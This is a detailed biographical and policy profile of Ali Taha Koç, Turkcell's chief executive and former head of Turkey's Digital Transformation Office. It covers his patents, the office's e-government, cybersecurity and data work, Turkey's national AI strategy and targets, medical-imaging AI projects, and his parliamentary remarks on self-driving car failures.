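# Ali Taha Koç: career, Turkey's Digital Transformation Office and his views on AI

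## Education, career and posts held

Ali Taha Koç is a Turkish electrical engineer and the chief executive of Turkcell, Turkey's largest telecom operator. From September 2018 to October 2023 he headed the Digital Transformation Office of the Presidency of Turkey, which coordinated e-government, public data, cybersecurity and AI until the government closed it in 2025. He comes up in discussions of AI policy mainly because the office prepared Turkey's first national AI strategy with the Ministry of Industry and Technology, but also because Turkcell is building data centres and cloud services that will run some of Turkey's AI. He is a different person from Ali Yıldırım Koç, a businessman from the family behind Koç Holding and former president of the football club Fenerbahçe.

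| Date | Post or step | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Birth | Ankara |
| 2001 | Degree in electrical and electronics engineering | Bilkent University, Ankara |
| After 2001 | Master's and doctorate in electrical engineering | University of Texas at Dallas |
| From 2006 | Research and development engineer | Intel, United States |
| 2014 | Chief adviser | Prime Ministry |
| From 2014 | Head of information technology | Presidency |
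| 2018 to 2023 (one source has 2014 as the start) | Board member | Türksat |
| 12 September 2018 to October 2023 | Head of the office | Digital Transformation Office |
| From 13 October 2023 | Chief executive | Turkcell |
| From October 2024 | Board member | GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile network operators |
| From July 2026 | Chair of the Technology Group | GSMA |

Most of the public information on Koç's career before Turkcell comes from a single official biography, which employers and conference organisers have reprinted with small changes. Agreement among these pages therefore adds little evidence, and the few places where they disagree are more useful.

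### Education and research

Koç studied electrical and electronics engineering at Bilkent on a full scholarship and graduated in 2001. He then took a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Texas at Dallas, again on full scholarships, according to his biography on the GSMA website.

Koç told the parliamentary committee on industry and technology on 12 January 2023, when he appeared as head of the office, that he specialised in wireless communication and had a doctorate in the field (Turkish parliament (TBMM), *Sanayi, Ticaret, Enerji, Tabii Kaynaklar, Bilgi ve Teknoloji Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi*, 2023). A member had asked why village children could not get online for lessons during the pandemic if 94 percent of households had internet access. Koç replied that having access was different from having high-speed coverage, and that Turkey's terrain made it very hard to reach everyone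 with ground stations alone. Ayhan Altıntaş, one of the members questioning him, had been his teacher, and Koç joked that his old professor had put his student on the spot again.

He joined Intel in 2006. His work there can be reconstructed from the papers and patents he produced with the same few colleagues for years. *Selected Publications*, a list kept by one of them, the Intel researcher Satish Chandra Jha, includes two of the papers: a 2013 magazine article on the energy use of mobile internet applications on LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard, and a 2014 journal paper with Koç as first author, "Device Power Saving and Latency Optimization in LTE-A Networks Through DRX Configuration".

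Discontinuous reception (DRX) lets a phone on an LTE network switch off its receiver and wake at set intervals to check for incoming data. Longer sleeps save battery but delay incoming data, because the network has to wait until the phone next wakes. The 2014 paper is about choosing DRX settings with both battery use and delay in mind.

A patent that Intel applied for in December 2014 takes the same mechanism into a harder case. Jha, Koc and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms to optimize and align discontinuous reception configuration*, dealt with phones that can also find and contact each other directly, without going through the base station. Such phones look for each other in scheduled windows. If a window falls while the phone would otherwise be asleep, the phone has to wake an extra time. The first claim, in RPX's entry for the application, sets out a base station that works in two steps:

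1. It determines whether the phone can send and receive at practically the same moment, or receive on two frequencies at once.
2. Depending on the answer, it sets the phone's sleep schedule so that the waking period overlaps with the discovery window.

A phone with a suitable radio can then do both jobs while waking up only once. Mobile standards typically improve through modest, practical changes like this one.

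The patent database Trea lists another patent, from March 2019, on coordinating discontinuous reception, with "Ali T. Koc" as the named inventor. It also lists related Intel patents on distinguishing fixed devices from mobile ones and on phones connected to two base stations at once. All of these patents concern radio networking rather than machine learning. Koç later spoke about AI as an engineer and administrator, without a research record in the subject.

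### How many patents?

Koç's biographies give different patent counts. Turkcell's *Genel Müdür Atama Kararı* (2023), the stock-exchange notice of his appointment, gives 61 patents and 23 journal articles, as does OECD's *Ali Taha Koç*, a speaker page from his time at the Digital Transformation Office. GSMA also gives 61 patents. MWC Barcelona's *Ali Taha Koc*, written for the mobile industry's annual congress after he had moved to Turkcell, gives 63. STM ThinkTech's *Dr. Ali Taha KOÇ*, written while he headed the office, gives 73.

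The patent counts probably differ because people counted different things at different times (applications, granted patents, patents in several countries) and nobody reconciled the results. None of the biographies defines "patent". A count can grow for years after an inventor leaves, since patent offices are slow, but that doesn't fit the order of the figures. The highest number is on one of the older pages, and GSMA's page, which describes him as Turkcell's chief executive, is back at 61.

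US patent records show a higher number than any of them. Patent Leaderboard's *Ali Koc*, which counts US grants up to the end of 2025, lists 123 patents under that name: 82 at Intel, 33 at IBM and 8 at Apple. But the IBM patents almost certainly belong to a namesake. They concern supply chains and order fulfilment in retail, have entirely different co-inventors and run to the end of 2025, when Koç had been back in Turkey for eleven years.

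Some patents listing Ali T. Koc as an inventor were granted to Apple, which bought most of Intel's smartphone-modem business, along with patents, in 2019. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Ali T. Koc* includes one for a method of managing how a phone moves between connected and idle states. The application dates from January 2020, and Apple received the patent in March 2022. The inventors are Maruti Gupta, Ali T. Koc and Rath Vannithamby, all three of whom are also named on the 2013 magazine article. Companies often file follow-up applications on an old invention, and the original inventors' names stay on them.

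The database lists 90 US patents under Koç's name from Intel and Apple combined. This is an upper estimate because the database matches people by name. It also overstates the number of separate ideas, since some titles recur, such as "Power headroom reporting with dual connectivity", which appears in January 2023 and again in October 2024. The records give no reason to think that the official figure of 61 is inflated, and if anything it is out of date. Only the biographies support the claim that Koç was among Intel's ten most productive inventors in 2013, though a patent count of this size makes it plausible.

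### Return to Turkey and the Presidency

Koç went back to Turkey in 2014 and became chief adviser at the Prime Ministry. Later that year he moved to the Presidency as head of information technology. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, until then prime minister, became President the same year.

His main project there was the State Information Coordination Center (Devlet Bilgi Koordinasyon Merkezi), a unit in the Presidency's security policies department. According to Turkcell's notice, he managed its creation, and its job was to secure a flow of information from all ministries and security units. The accounts differ on where the information went. MWC Barcelona's version says it went to the Presidency, which would make the center a collection point, while GSMA's says it moved between ministries and security units, which is closer to an exchange. Turkcell's Turkish text has the information coming "from" the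 ministries, which fits MWC Barcelona's version better. The biographies don't say what kinds of data the center received or under what legal limits.

Koç's next career step followed from Turkey's move to a presidential system. In April 2017 voters approved constitutional amendments that abolished the post of prime minister and gave executive power to the President. The new system took effect in July 2018, after that June's elections, and the Prime Ministry, where Koç had started in 2014, ceased to exist. Presidential decrees can create or close public bodies without an act of parliament, and Erdoğan's first set up four offices attached directly to the Presidency, for digital transformation, finance, human resources and investment.

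Erdoğan appointed Koç head of the Digital Transformation Office on 12 September 2018. Koç held the post for five years, during which he also taught master's and doctoral courses in his old department at Bilkent.

He also sat on the board of Türksat, the state-owned satellite and cable company that runs the technical side of the e-Government Gateway, the single website and app for public services. Bilkent University's *EEE Graduate Dr. Ali Taha Koç was Appointed CEO of Turkcell* dates the seat from 2018 to 2023, while Zonebourse's *Ali Taha Koç*, a profile on an investors' website, lists him as a director since 2014 and still in the post. Turkcell's notice puts the Türksat seat in the past tense, so the profile seems out of date, which makes its start date less trustworthy too. The 2018 date is also plausible because Koç took charge that year of the service that Türksat was running. Digital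 TV Europe's *Turkcell names Ali Taha Koç as new CEO* (2023) calls him Türksat's chairman, but the official biographies all list him as a board member, and it is unlikely that every one of them understated his rank.

### The move to Turkcell

Murat Erkan left Turkcell after four years as chief executive, and the company's chairman, Bülent Aksu, replaced him on 14 September 2023. Aksu left the post eleven days later, and the company gave no reason, according to Digital TV Europe.

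While the post was vacant, the aviation news site Haber Aero reported that the names in circulation were Koç, Turkish Airlines finance chief Murat Şeker, and İbrahim Eren, a former head of the state broadcaster TRT. All three came from the state or, in Şeker's case, from a company it partly owns. Turkcell's board chose Koç unanimously on 13 October 2023, effective the same day.

The shortlist is less surprising given who controls Turkcell. The company is listed in New York and Istanbul, but its largest shareholder since 2020 has been the Turkey Wealth Fund, the state's holding company for public assets, which owns 26.2 percent and has the right to nominate a majority of the board. President Erdoğan chaired the fund when Koç was appointed, and Koç's previous office had also answered to him. The board's unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of an open contest than it would be at a company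 with dispersed owners.

Koç's own testimony gives a second reason for unease. At the hearing in January 2023, nine months before the move, he told members that his office always recommended BiP, Turkcell's messaging app, to users. He described a strategy, then being prepared, for public institutions to stop building their own data centres and buy computing from commercial cloud providers. He also described state incentives for data centres, with free land, seven years of social-security contributions and cheaper electricity to come. Turkcell sells cloud services and builds data centres. A senior official who shapes a market and then takes over one of its larger firms has at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, whatever his motives.

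The conflict of interest remains, but favouritism towards Turkcell during his time in office is a poor reading of what Koç said in the same testimony. He mentioned BiP in reply to a member worried about dependence on foreign platforms, and he also brought up Yaay, a social network from Turkcell's rival Türk Telekom. He was promoting Turkish products in general. He said the cloud strategy was also meant to draw Amazon, Google and Microsoft to Turkey, which would hardly shelter a domestic operator. There is also a business case for his appointment. Bilkent University points to his experience in both government and global technology companies, and few candidates could match his doctorate in wireless communication, years of research at Intel and five years of running national digital services.

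### Turkcell's investments under Koç

Koç called 2025 an "investment year" for Turkcell. The fullest set of figures is the company's own, from his press conference on 6 March 2026, which Daily Sabah's *Turkcell to invest 25% of revenue in 2026 to accelerate growth* (2026) covers.

Revenue in 2025 was 241 billion lira, up 10.7 percent, and net profit from continuing operations was 17.8 billion, up 22.6 percent. The company planned to invest about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, which would be roughly 60 billion lira based on 2025 revenue.

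Data centres and cloud services are the part of Turkcell's business most directly relevant to AI. Turkcell had invested a total of €585 million in data centres by the end of 2025, which may include spending from before Koç's time there. Revenue from data centres and cloud rose from 3.5 billion to 5.1 billion lira in a year, a real increase of 45 percent. The business has more than 4,000 companies as customers but still brings in only about 2 percent of the group's revenue.

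The largest project is a $3 billion joint investment with Google Cloud to set up Turkey's first "hyperscale" cloud region, a cluster of very large data centres like those that global cloud companies operate. The partners also plan to offer AI services from it. Customers will be able to encrypt their data with keys they hold themselves, and the data will be stored on infrastructure under Turkish regulation. Koç presented this as a guarantee of Turkey's data sovereignty. Customer-held keys do protect data, since a provider without the key cannot simply read what it stores. But the project leaves Turkey relying on an American company for the technology, and Koç had told parliament in January 2023 that "digital freedom" depended above all on developing domestic products.

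Turkcell won 160 megahertz of radio spectrum at the 5G auction of 16 October 2025. More spectrum lets a mobile network carry more data for more users at once. According to Koç, Turkcell won about 25 percent more than its nearest competitor, and he set 1 April 2026 as the launch date for the service. The company also extended its fibre network by 405,000 households in 2025, to 6.3 million homes, and won a tender to use fibre lines belonging to BOTAŞ, the state pipeline operator, for another fifteen years.

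Two of these assets, the spectrum and the BOTAŞ lines, came from the state. Telecom operators everywhere depend on government licences, but at Turkcell the state is also the controlling shareholder, and Koç, the chief executive, used to run one of the President's offices. When he speaks about national digital policy now, he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Industry posts

Koç also holds several board seats that come with his Turkcell job or followed it. He is on the boards of Togg, a Turkish electric car maker, and Siro, which develops batteries and other energy storage. GSMA's biography lists him as chairman of m-TOD, the Turkish mobile operators' association, while MWC Barcelona's lists him only as a board member; he may have become chairman after the MWC Barcelona biography was written. That biography also lists a board seat at ULAK, a Turkish maker of mobile network equipment.

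Koç's international posts are with GSMA, an association with more than 1,000 member companies. In October 2024, Turkcell announced his first election to GSMA's board. He became chair of the association's Technology Group in July 2026, according to Gün's *Turkcell Genel Müdürü Dr. Ali Taha Koç, GSMA Teknoloji Grubu Başkanı oldu* (2026), and chaired the group's meetings in New Delhi on 5 October. The same day, TGRT Haber's *Turkcell Genel Müdürü Ali Taha Koç Dünya GSM Birliği Yönetim Kurulu'na ikinci kez seçildi* (2026) reported that Koç, still Turkcell's chief executive, had been re-elected to the 26-member board for 2027 and 2028.

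## What the Digital Transformation Office was and did

Presidential Decree No. 1 of 10 July 2018 created the office, two months before Koç took charge of it. Article 525 made it a public body under the Presidency with its own legal personality, its own budget, and administrative and financial autonomy, according to the 2024 audit by Sayıştay (2025), Turkey's Court of Accounts. Sayıştay's audit for 2022, when Koç ran the office, cites the same article.

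The office's autonomy had limits. Article 528 of the decree, in the consolidated text on the website of TÜBİTAK (2024), the state research council, requires the head to run the office in line with the aims, policies and strategies that the President sets, and makes the head answerable to the President for its management. *183 Nolu Cumhurbaşkanlığı Kararnamesi Kapsamında Cumhurbaşkanlığı Ofislerine Yönelik Gerçekleşen Değişiklikler* (Dilaveroğlu, 2025) collects objections from several Turkish jurists who thought this arrangement was muddled. Article 533 required the office's managers to follow the President's "orders and directives". Gözler, one of the jurists, argued that only a superior in the same hierarchy can give orders and that a body with its own legal personality is outside the hierarchy, so the office would have to lose its separate personality if the President was to give orders.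 Nacak, another jurist, reached much the same conclusion.

In practice, the autonomy mostly affected how the office handled money. The office was exempt from the laws on public procurement, public financial management and travel allowances. Sayıştay still audited it and reported to parliament, and found its 2024 accounts reliable. Because it was exempt from the financial management law, the office didn't have to set up an internal control system. It could hire an internal auditor, and was still working on that in 2024. The President was also supposed to issue a regulation on the offices' budgets and accounts, but it was still a draft six years after the founding decree.

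The office was small. In 2024, the year after Koç left, it had 121 staff under an acting head and spent 708 million lira, including 512 million on goods and services. The Presidency's budget supplied 293 million, plus 200 million to keep the e-Government Gateway running. The Treasury added 180 million for e-government projects in Northern Cyprus.

### What it could order and what it could only coordinate

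Sayıştay lists thirteen duties, which come down to these:

- **E-government:** lead the digital transformation of the public sector, write its road map, act as intermediary for online services, and bring companies, universities and civil society into their design.
- **Data and AI:** develop strategies for using big data in the public sector, and lead and coordinate AI applications in priority projects.
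- **Security:** develop projects that improve information security and cybersecurity.
- **Purchasing:** set a strategy for buying digital technology cost-effectively, promote Turkish products, and give the Presidency's budget department an opinion on other bodies' investment proposals.
- **State register:** coordinate the electronic listing of every unit of the state, at home and abroad.
- **Everything else:** propose policies, support projects in its field, and carry out any other duty the President assigned.

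Most of the verbs in this list are soft, and nothing in it let the office order a ministry to put a service online or fix a weak system. The office also had no provincial branches, while a ministry runs services through its own hierarchy, often with branches in every province that the minister can direct.

The office could demand information from any public body for its research under article 531, and issue administrative rules within its own field under article 534. Its opinions on investment proposals probably gave it some leverage too, since ministries want their projects funded. But it needed the President to sign a circular for anything that had to bind the whole state, as he did for cybersecurity in 2019.

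Decree No. 48 of October 2019 gave each of the four presidential offices its own chapter and specified their departments. It made the Digital Transformation Office's legal unit responsible for coordinating draft legislation on digital transformation. Article 527/A also gave the head of the office the title "Public Digital Transformation Leader", though the title suggests more power than it carried.

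### E-government

The e-Government Gateway was the office's most visible work, although it was ten years old when the office opened. Koç gave the parliamentary committee these figures in January 2023, as the TBMM minutes record:

| Measure | Koç's figure |
|---|---|
| Services at the launch in 2008 | 22 |
| Services in January 2023 | Over 6,700, from more than 940 institutions |
| Users at the end of 2022 | About 62 million |
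| Logins in 2022 | 3.5 billion, 42 to 43 percent of them from the mobile app |
| Use among people aged 30 to 44 | 97 percent |
| Use among people over 65 | 74 percent |

With so many services, people often did not know the name of the one they needed, so the office grouped them by subject. "My Vehicles", which opened in June 2020, puts tax, tolls, traffic fines and emissions appointments on one page, although four ministries handle them. By January 2023 people had used it 380 million times. A similar page on working life, which shows people how many days they have left until retirement, passed 400 million uses in about a year. Staff had also made 80,000 home visits to people over 65 who requested them, to give them a password and a short lesson.

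Koç said 92 percent of eligible people used the gateway, though the share was about 95 percent based on his own estimate that 65 to 66 million people were old enough to have an account. When the committee's chairman asked how other countries compared, Koç replied that Germany and Britain were at 40 to 50 percent, without naming a source, and that the countries ahead of Turkey were mostly small. He said Estonia had three million people, which is more than twice its actual population.

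Tacettin Bayır, an MP from İzmir, interrupted to say that the figure could not be a proper measure because children and grandchildren in Turkey get the password from a parent or brother and use the account for them. He later said that he did not mean this as opposition, and that he expected the percentages to become more realistic in fifteen or twenty years, when today's children would be using their own accounts.

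Bayır had a point, and a story Koç had just told supports it. On one of the home visits, Koç spent half an hour explaining the gateway to an elderly woman, who then told him he had explained it well and should now explain it to her nephew. She would count as a user. The 62 million figure is still a fairly good measure of how many people get public services without queueing at an office, because the woman gets her service whoever types. Another MP, Semra Kaplan Kıvırcık, compared grandchildren to a pair of glasses. But the figure is too high as a measure of how many people can use digital services themselves, most likely by the largest margin among the over-65s.

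The login count has a different weakness, which is that it overstates how many trips people avoided. Koç multiplied 3.5 billion logins by an average of 2.7 services each to get about 10 billion transactions, and described each login as a trip to a government office avoided. Many people log in just to look something up (Kıvırcık told the committee that she was always checking things), and few of them would have gone to an office to do it.

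International rankings are a better check because the office did not produce them. Koç cited 48th place among 193 countries in the UN's e-government index, 16th of 35 in a European benchmark, and 18th in a World Bank assessment. He said he cared less about the numbers than about moving up every year, and wanted to reach the top ten. In the UN's next survey, in 2024, Turkey rose to 27th. Koç had left by then, but much of the period between the two surveys fell in his term.

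### Data and the cloud

The office's main data project was a national data dictionary. Public bodies often record the same thing in different ways: one may store an address as a single line of text and another as a set of codes, or two may count "households" by different rules. Nobody can combine such records reliably until the bodies agree on what each field means. Koç said the dictionary would in future provide a common language, an inventory of the data the state holds, and standard formats.

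A simpler system of the same kind was already working. DETSİS, the state register in the office's list of duties, gives every public body a number, like a citizen's identity number. Public bodies use these numbers to send each other official letters electronically, and Koç told the chairman that every institution could now do so. Getting institutions to share data was harder. Ayhan Altıntaş, the MP who had once taught Koç, thought the office's most important achievement was a change of mentality, because Turkish institutions had never shared data willingly. Years earlier, the military mapping agency had refused him a digital map of the country, saying that maps were secret. But he said he still could not find out how many people had recently become Turkish citizens.

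Koç expected the planned move to commercial cloud providers to cut the state's spending on IT infrastructure by up to 50 percent, but he did not explain the estimate. The office's own security rules, in the 2019 circular, barred public bodies from keeping their data in cloud storage, except on their own systems or with domestic providers under their control. Using foreign providers would have required an exception or a new rule.

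The office was also slow to produce an overall plan for e-government. It began preparing a Digital Government Strategy in 2022, according to the European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal, four years after the decree required it to write a road map.

### Cybersecurity: from circular to auditors

The office went furthest beyond coordination in cybersecurity. Presidential circular 2019/12 set out 21 security measures for public institutions and operators of critical infrastructure, including storing critical data, such as population and health records, securely inside Turkey. Koç admitted that 21 items were not enough to work from, so the office expanded them step by step into the Information and Communication Security Guide.

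Institutions replied that they had read the guide but did not know how to check whether they complied, so the office wrote an audit guide. When the institutions asked who would do the audits, the office set up training with the Turkish Standards Institution, which certifies the auditors. By January 2023, fourteen companies and institutions had the certificate.

This was a sensible way to turn a one-page order into something an IT department could act on. It also got round the office's lack of direct authority, because the President gave the order and outside auditors checked the work. But there were only fourteen auditors, and if each of the 940 institutions on the gateway needed an audit, each auditor would have about 67 to do. Koç gave no figures for how many institutions had been audited or how they had done, so it is hard to tell how much the guide improved security.

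### A hacked system or a stolen password?

Altıntaş remarked that Koç had said little about weaknesses, and asked for examples of hacking on the gateway. He reasoned that there must have been some, since the office was adding another layer of security.

Koç answered that if someone steals a user's name and password, the user has been hacked but the system has not. He compared this to giving a burglar the key to your house. He said about 85 percent of attacks begin by tricking a person. He thought it was a great mistake to put the gateway's name next to the word "hacked", because the service depends on public trust, and he suggested that people who had publicly claimed it had been hacked were after attention.

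The distinction matters because a stolen password exposes one account, while a break-in to the system could expose all of them, and the remedies differ. But the operator still bears some responsibility for stolen passwords, because it decides how much a password alone can open. The gateway offered an optional second check, a code sent by text message. Only 918,000 people, about 1.5 percent of users, had turned it on. A stolen password was therefore enough to open more than 98 percent of accounts, and if Bayır was right, many families were sharing passwords. Kıvırcık, a keen user, learned of the option at the hearing and tried to turn it on there, but failed.

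Koç knew this, having said earlier in the same session that a username and password did not give enough security. He wanted all 62 million users to use text-message codes by the end of 2023, and perhaps to make the codes compulsory for some services. He had also said that every country and large institution gets hacked, and that they should be judged by how fast they notice. That attitude is healthier than treating talk of hacking as an insult to the gateway.

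Reports of leaks in those years fit neither of his two cases well. In April 2022 the journalist İbrahim Haskoloğlu wrote that hackers had shown him citizens' data from state websites, and posted images of identity cards, including President Erdoğan's. The authorities arrested him. In June 2023 Turkish media reported that a website was offering identity numbers, phone numbers and family details for most of the population. Officials denied that anyone had broken into the gateway.

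The data could be genuine even if the denials were true. The gateway connects users to hundreds of institutions that keep their own databases. An intruder in one of those databases, or an official who misuses access to it, can copy records in bulk without touching the gateway. Stealing passwords one at a time is a poor way to collect data on tens of millions of people. None of this proves where the data came from, but even if the gateway was not hacked, citizens' data may not have been safe, which presumably mattered more to them.

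### Did the office also serve the President's party?

Altıntaş also said at the hearing that the office carries out the instructions of the President, who is the chairman of a political party. He asked whether the office worked for the party too and, if so, whether it would do the same for other parties. He was thinking specifically of measuring on Twitter how much effect a party leader's speech had had.

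Koç did not answer. In his closing remarks he addressed other points that Altıntaş had made, said he had left some questions unanswered, and promised written replies. His silence is weak evidence, since the chairman had asked him to finish in ten minutes and several other questions also went unanswered. Altıntaş's question was fair even if the true answer was no. The duties in the decree do not include party work, but they end with "other duties" from the President, and a head who answers only to the President would find it hard to refuse one.

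### Closure and successors

The office outlasted Koç's departure by about a year and a half. Decree No. 177, which the Constitutional Court dates to 7 January 2025 (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2025), set up the office's successor, the Cybersecurity Presidency. On 28 March 2025, Decree No. 183 closed the office, along with the presidential offices for finance and human resources, and moved some of the finance office's duties to the investment office.

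Sayıştay's audit gives the closure date as 28 March 2024, which must be a misprint. The same audit covers the office's spending for all of 2024 and shows that it carried 42 million lira over into 2025. The audit also cites issue 32855 of the Official Gazette, which Dilaveroğlu dates to 28 March 2025. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* also gives the year as 2025.

| The office's work | Where it went |
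|---|---|
| Leading digital transformation and e-government | Cybersecurity Presidency |
| Leading AI applications in the public sector | Cybersecurity Presidency, with a dedicated directorate since December 2025 |
| Cybersecurity duties and assets | Cybersecurity Presidency |
| Electronic register of state units | Personnel and Principles directorate of the Presidency's General Secretariat |
| Posts of head and deputy head | Ended automatically |
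| Property, rights and debts | Left to the President to settle |

The wording transferred to the Cybersecurity Presidency in March 2025 was shorter than the office's old list and left out the road map, the purchasing strategy and the opinions on investment proposals.

*A New Era for Cybersecurity in Türkiye* (Ceyhan, 2025) reports that the Cybersecurity Presidency got its first head, Ümit Önal, on 24 October 2025, almost seven months after it took over e-government. It was to have 135 staff, hardly more than the office had, according to BTA's *Cyber Security Directorate Established in Turkiye*. Its security work has a firmer legal basis than the office's did, because it is backed by the Cybersecurity Law, an act of parliament in force since 19 March 2025, while the office relied on decrees and circulars.

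Erdoğan widened the Cybersecurity Presidency's remit again on 24 December 2025, when he signed Decree No. 192. The decree created a General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence inside the Cybersecurity Presidency and gave it, among other things, the legislative work on AI in the public sector, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Decree No. 192 amending the Presidential Decree*. Mondaq's *Amendment to the Duties and Responsibilities of the Cyber Security Presidency* explains that the decree also put the Cybersecurity Presidency in charge of the legal and institutional framework of the "digital state". *Turkey Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Directorate Through Presidential Decree* (Werner, 2026) adds that the December changes covered cloud infrastructure too. Koç had told parliament almost three years earlier that a public cloud strategy was on the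 way.

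## The national AI strategy and Koç's public views on AI

The office took up AI through its data work. Its founding decree gave it duties in both data and AI, and in October 2019 Decree No. 48 created a department within it for big data and AI applications. Koç told parliament in January 2023 that the office's staff were all engineers, some with doctorates in computing. This allowed the office to build systems as well as write policy.

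The office wrote Turkey's first AI strategy with the Ministry of Industry and Technology. Erdoğan signed the circular that put it into force, 2021/18, on 19 August 2021, and the Official Gazette printed it the next day as Cumhurbaşkanlığı's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi (2021-2025)* (2021). The public launch followed on 24 August, according to Moroğlu Arseven's *MA*, a law firm's newsletter, which lists six priorities:

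- training AI experts and increasing employment in the field
- supporting research, entrepreneurship and innovation
- widening access to good data and technical infrastructure
- making rules that speed up social and economic adjustment
- strengthening international cooperation
- speeding up changes in industry and the workforce

The national AI strategy set 24 objectives and 119 measures, and made an institution responsible for each measure. A steering board of the vice president, deputy ministers and heads of public bodies oversaw the work and had met four times by February 2025.

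### The targets for 2025

Yusuf Tancan, the office's acting head, gave a parliamentary inquiry on AI the fullest account of the strategy's progress on 4 February 2025, eleven months before the strategy was due to end. The minutes are in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025).

| Target for the end of 2025 | Tancan's figures, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 people working in AI | None given |
| 1,000 people working in AI in central and local government | None given |
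| AI contributes 5 percent of GDP | None given |
| 10,000 people with postgraduate degrees in AI | 357 postgraduate programmes and 3,301 theses, but no count of graduates |
| A place in the top 20 of international AI indices | 34th of 83 countries in one index and 53rd of 188 in another, both for 2024 |

Turkey appears to have clearly missed the top-20 target, although it did move up. Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz said it rose from 44th in 2021 to 34th by the end of 2024, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye aims to boost AI competitiveness with new action plan*. It would have had to climb another 14 places in the strategy's final year. The postgraduate target is harder to judge, because some master's degrees require no thesis and Tancan did not say how many years the 3,301 theses covered.

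The GDP target was badly designed. Turkey's economy was worth about $900 billion in 2022, so 5 percent would have been about $45 billion, or $900,000 a year for each of the 50,000 AI workers. The target makes sense only if it includes productivity gains in every other industry, but then someone has to work out how much of a factory's extra output is due to AI. In a written question published by TBMM as the strategy entered its last year, an MP asked what AI had contributed to GDP by the end of 2024, but Tancan did not mention it.

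Koç made a similar mistake at the 2023 hearing. He said that AI would reach an economic size of $15 trillion by 2030, and that with 50,000 people in the field Turkey could take a very large share of this "market". The number goes back to a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC of how much AI would add to world output, much of it in ordinary businesses that use AI. Two years after the hearing, Tancan used the figure correctly and put the actual AI market at $277 billion in 2024.

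Tancan also reported that institutions had completed 60 percent of the first action plan, for 2021 to 2024. That figure does not show whether the completed measures brought any of the five targets closer. An updated plan with 71 new actions took effect on 24 July 2024, according to AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024).

### The plan that followed

The next plan took effect on 18 August 2026 under Circular 2026/9, almost eight months after the strategy ended. Erdoğan had presented the plan at a summit in Istanbul that June, according to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Türkiye's new AI action plan*. The circular credits the old strategy with "significant gains", according to Moroğlu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*.

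*Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, 2026), the industry ministry's action plan, lists 16 actions for the years to 2030. Its main goals are 10,000 advanced AI specialists, 100,000 people who can apply AI at work, one gigawatt of data-centre capacity and $10 billion of private investment. These goals are easier to measure than a share of GDP. The ministry also intends to run a public website that marks each action green, yellow or red, so outsiders should no longer have to rely on officials' statements about the completion rate.

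The President will chair a new National AI Board. The ministry alone will handle the secretariat work, which it used to share with the office. The Cybersecurity Presidency, which took over the office's AI work, will coordinate technical safety evaluations. High-impact systems must undergo one before launch and again at each major update. These evaluations are a significant addition, since Koç's strategy was mainly about building up an industry.

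### Brain scans and mammograms

The AI project that Koç described in most detail to parliament started from Turkey's heavy use of MRI. By his figures, Turkey takes 12,462 scans per machine, against an OECD average of 5,191. The office and doctors at Gazi University in Ankara used brain scans to train a system that looks for abnormalities. It assesses a new scan in five to ten seconds and, if something looks wrong, alerts a doctor, who makes the decision. The alerts are meant to let urgent patients be seen sooner.

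Koç told the committee about a woman whose scan set off an alert while she was still in the machine. Her doctor saw at once that she needed a biopsy. Without the system, Koç said, the radiologist's report alone would have taken a week or two.

The story is good evidence that the system is fast but little evidence that it is accurate, and neither Koç nor Tancan gave an error rate. Because the system sorts the queue, a patient whose tumour it misses may wait longer than before as other people move ahead. In January 2023 the system was running at Gazi and Ankara universities, in Bursa and in Erzincan, and Koç hoped to extend it to the whole country. Two years later Tancan listed the Gazi, Başkent and Ankara university hospitals. By then the office had obtained a patent, and the scientific write-up was still under way.

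Better figures exist for a sister project on mammograms, which the national cancer-screening programme began using in February 2024. Tancan said that in tests on data from more than 700,000 people, the system caught 87 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 90 percent of healthy people. If 50 of every 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, which is a realistic rate, the system would flag about 44 of them along with about 995 healthy women, so only one flagged woman in 24 would have cancer. Koç said that the office wanted to support doctors, not replace them, and a system with these error rates could hardly replace them.

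### A necessity for Turkey

Koç told the committee that AI was "not a matter of choice for Turkey but a necessity". He argued that it would raise productivity and open new markets, and that Turkey's large, well-connected population gave it plenty of data to work with. He said thinking machines were no longer "a doomsday scenario, as in science-fiction films" and would make every part of life more liveable.

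He supported this with a list of uses, from health and farming to games and art. These are reasons to want AI, but they don't show that it is safe. In fairness, the hearing took place only six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which he did not mention.

He also showed a deepfake, a video that AI alters or generates to make someone appear to say or do something. The office had animated the portrait of the mathematician Cahit Arf on the ten-lira note and made it deliver a 1959 talk on whether machines can think. Koç had to supply the voice himself because there was no recording of Arf's voice to train on. He used the video to show what the technology could do and why it needs data, but did not discuss how forgers might use it.

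### Where the training data runs out

Koç was more cautious about self-driving cars and spent a good part of his talk on their failures. He showed videos in which a Tesla mistook a horse-drawn cart for a lorry and then a person, an image-recognition system read a 35 speed sign as 85, and a car drove into a vehicle lying on its side across two lanes while older cars steered round it. He explained nearly all of these failures by saying that AI can interpret only what it has learned, and that nobody had taught these systems about carts or overturned vehicles.

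His most serious example was a car that killed a cyclist in the dark while its safety driver was using a phone. Koç said that only half of the bicycle was visible and that the software was built to detect people between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, so it did not recognise a half-visible person.

Tancan showed parliament what appears to be the same crash and said the car was Uber's. US investigators found a different cause. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians away from a crossing. The fault was in the designers' assumptions, and more data alone might not have corrected it.

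Koç concluded that every country should build its own database. That would help with horse-drawn carts, which are more common on some countries' roads than on others. It would do little about overturned lorries, which are rare everywhere, or about signs altered to fool the software. He then assured the committee that cars from Togg, whose board he now sits on, would not have such problems. He gave no technical reason for this, and his own argument implies that Togg's cars would have the same problems.

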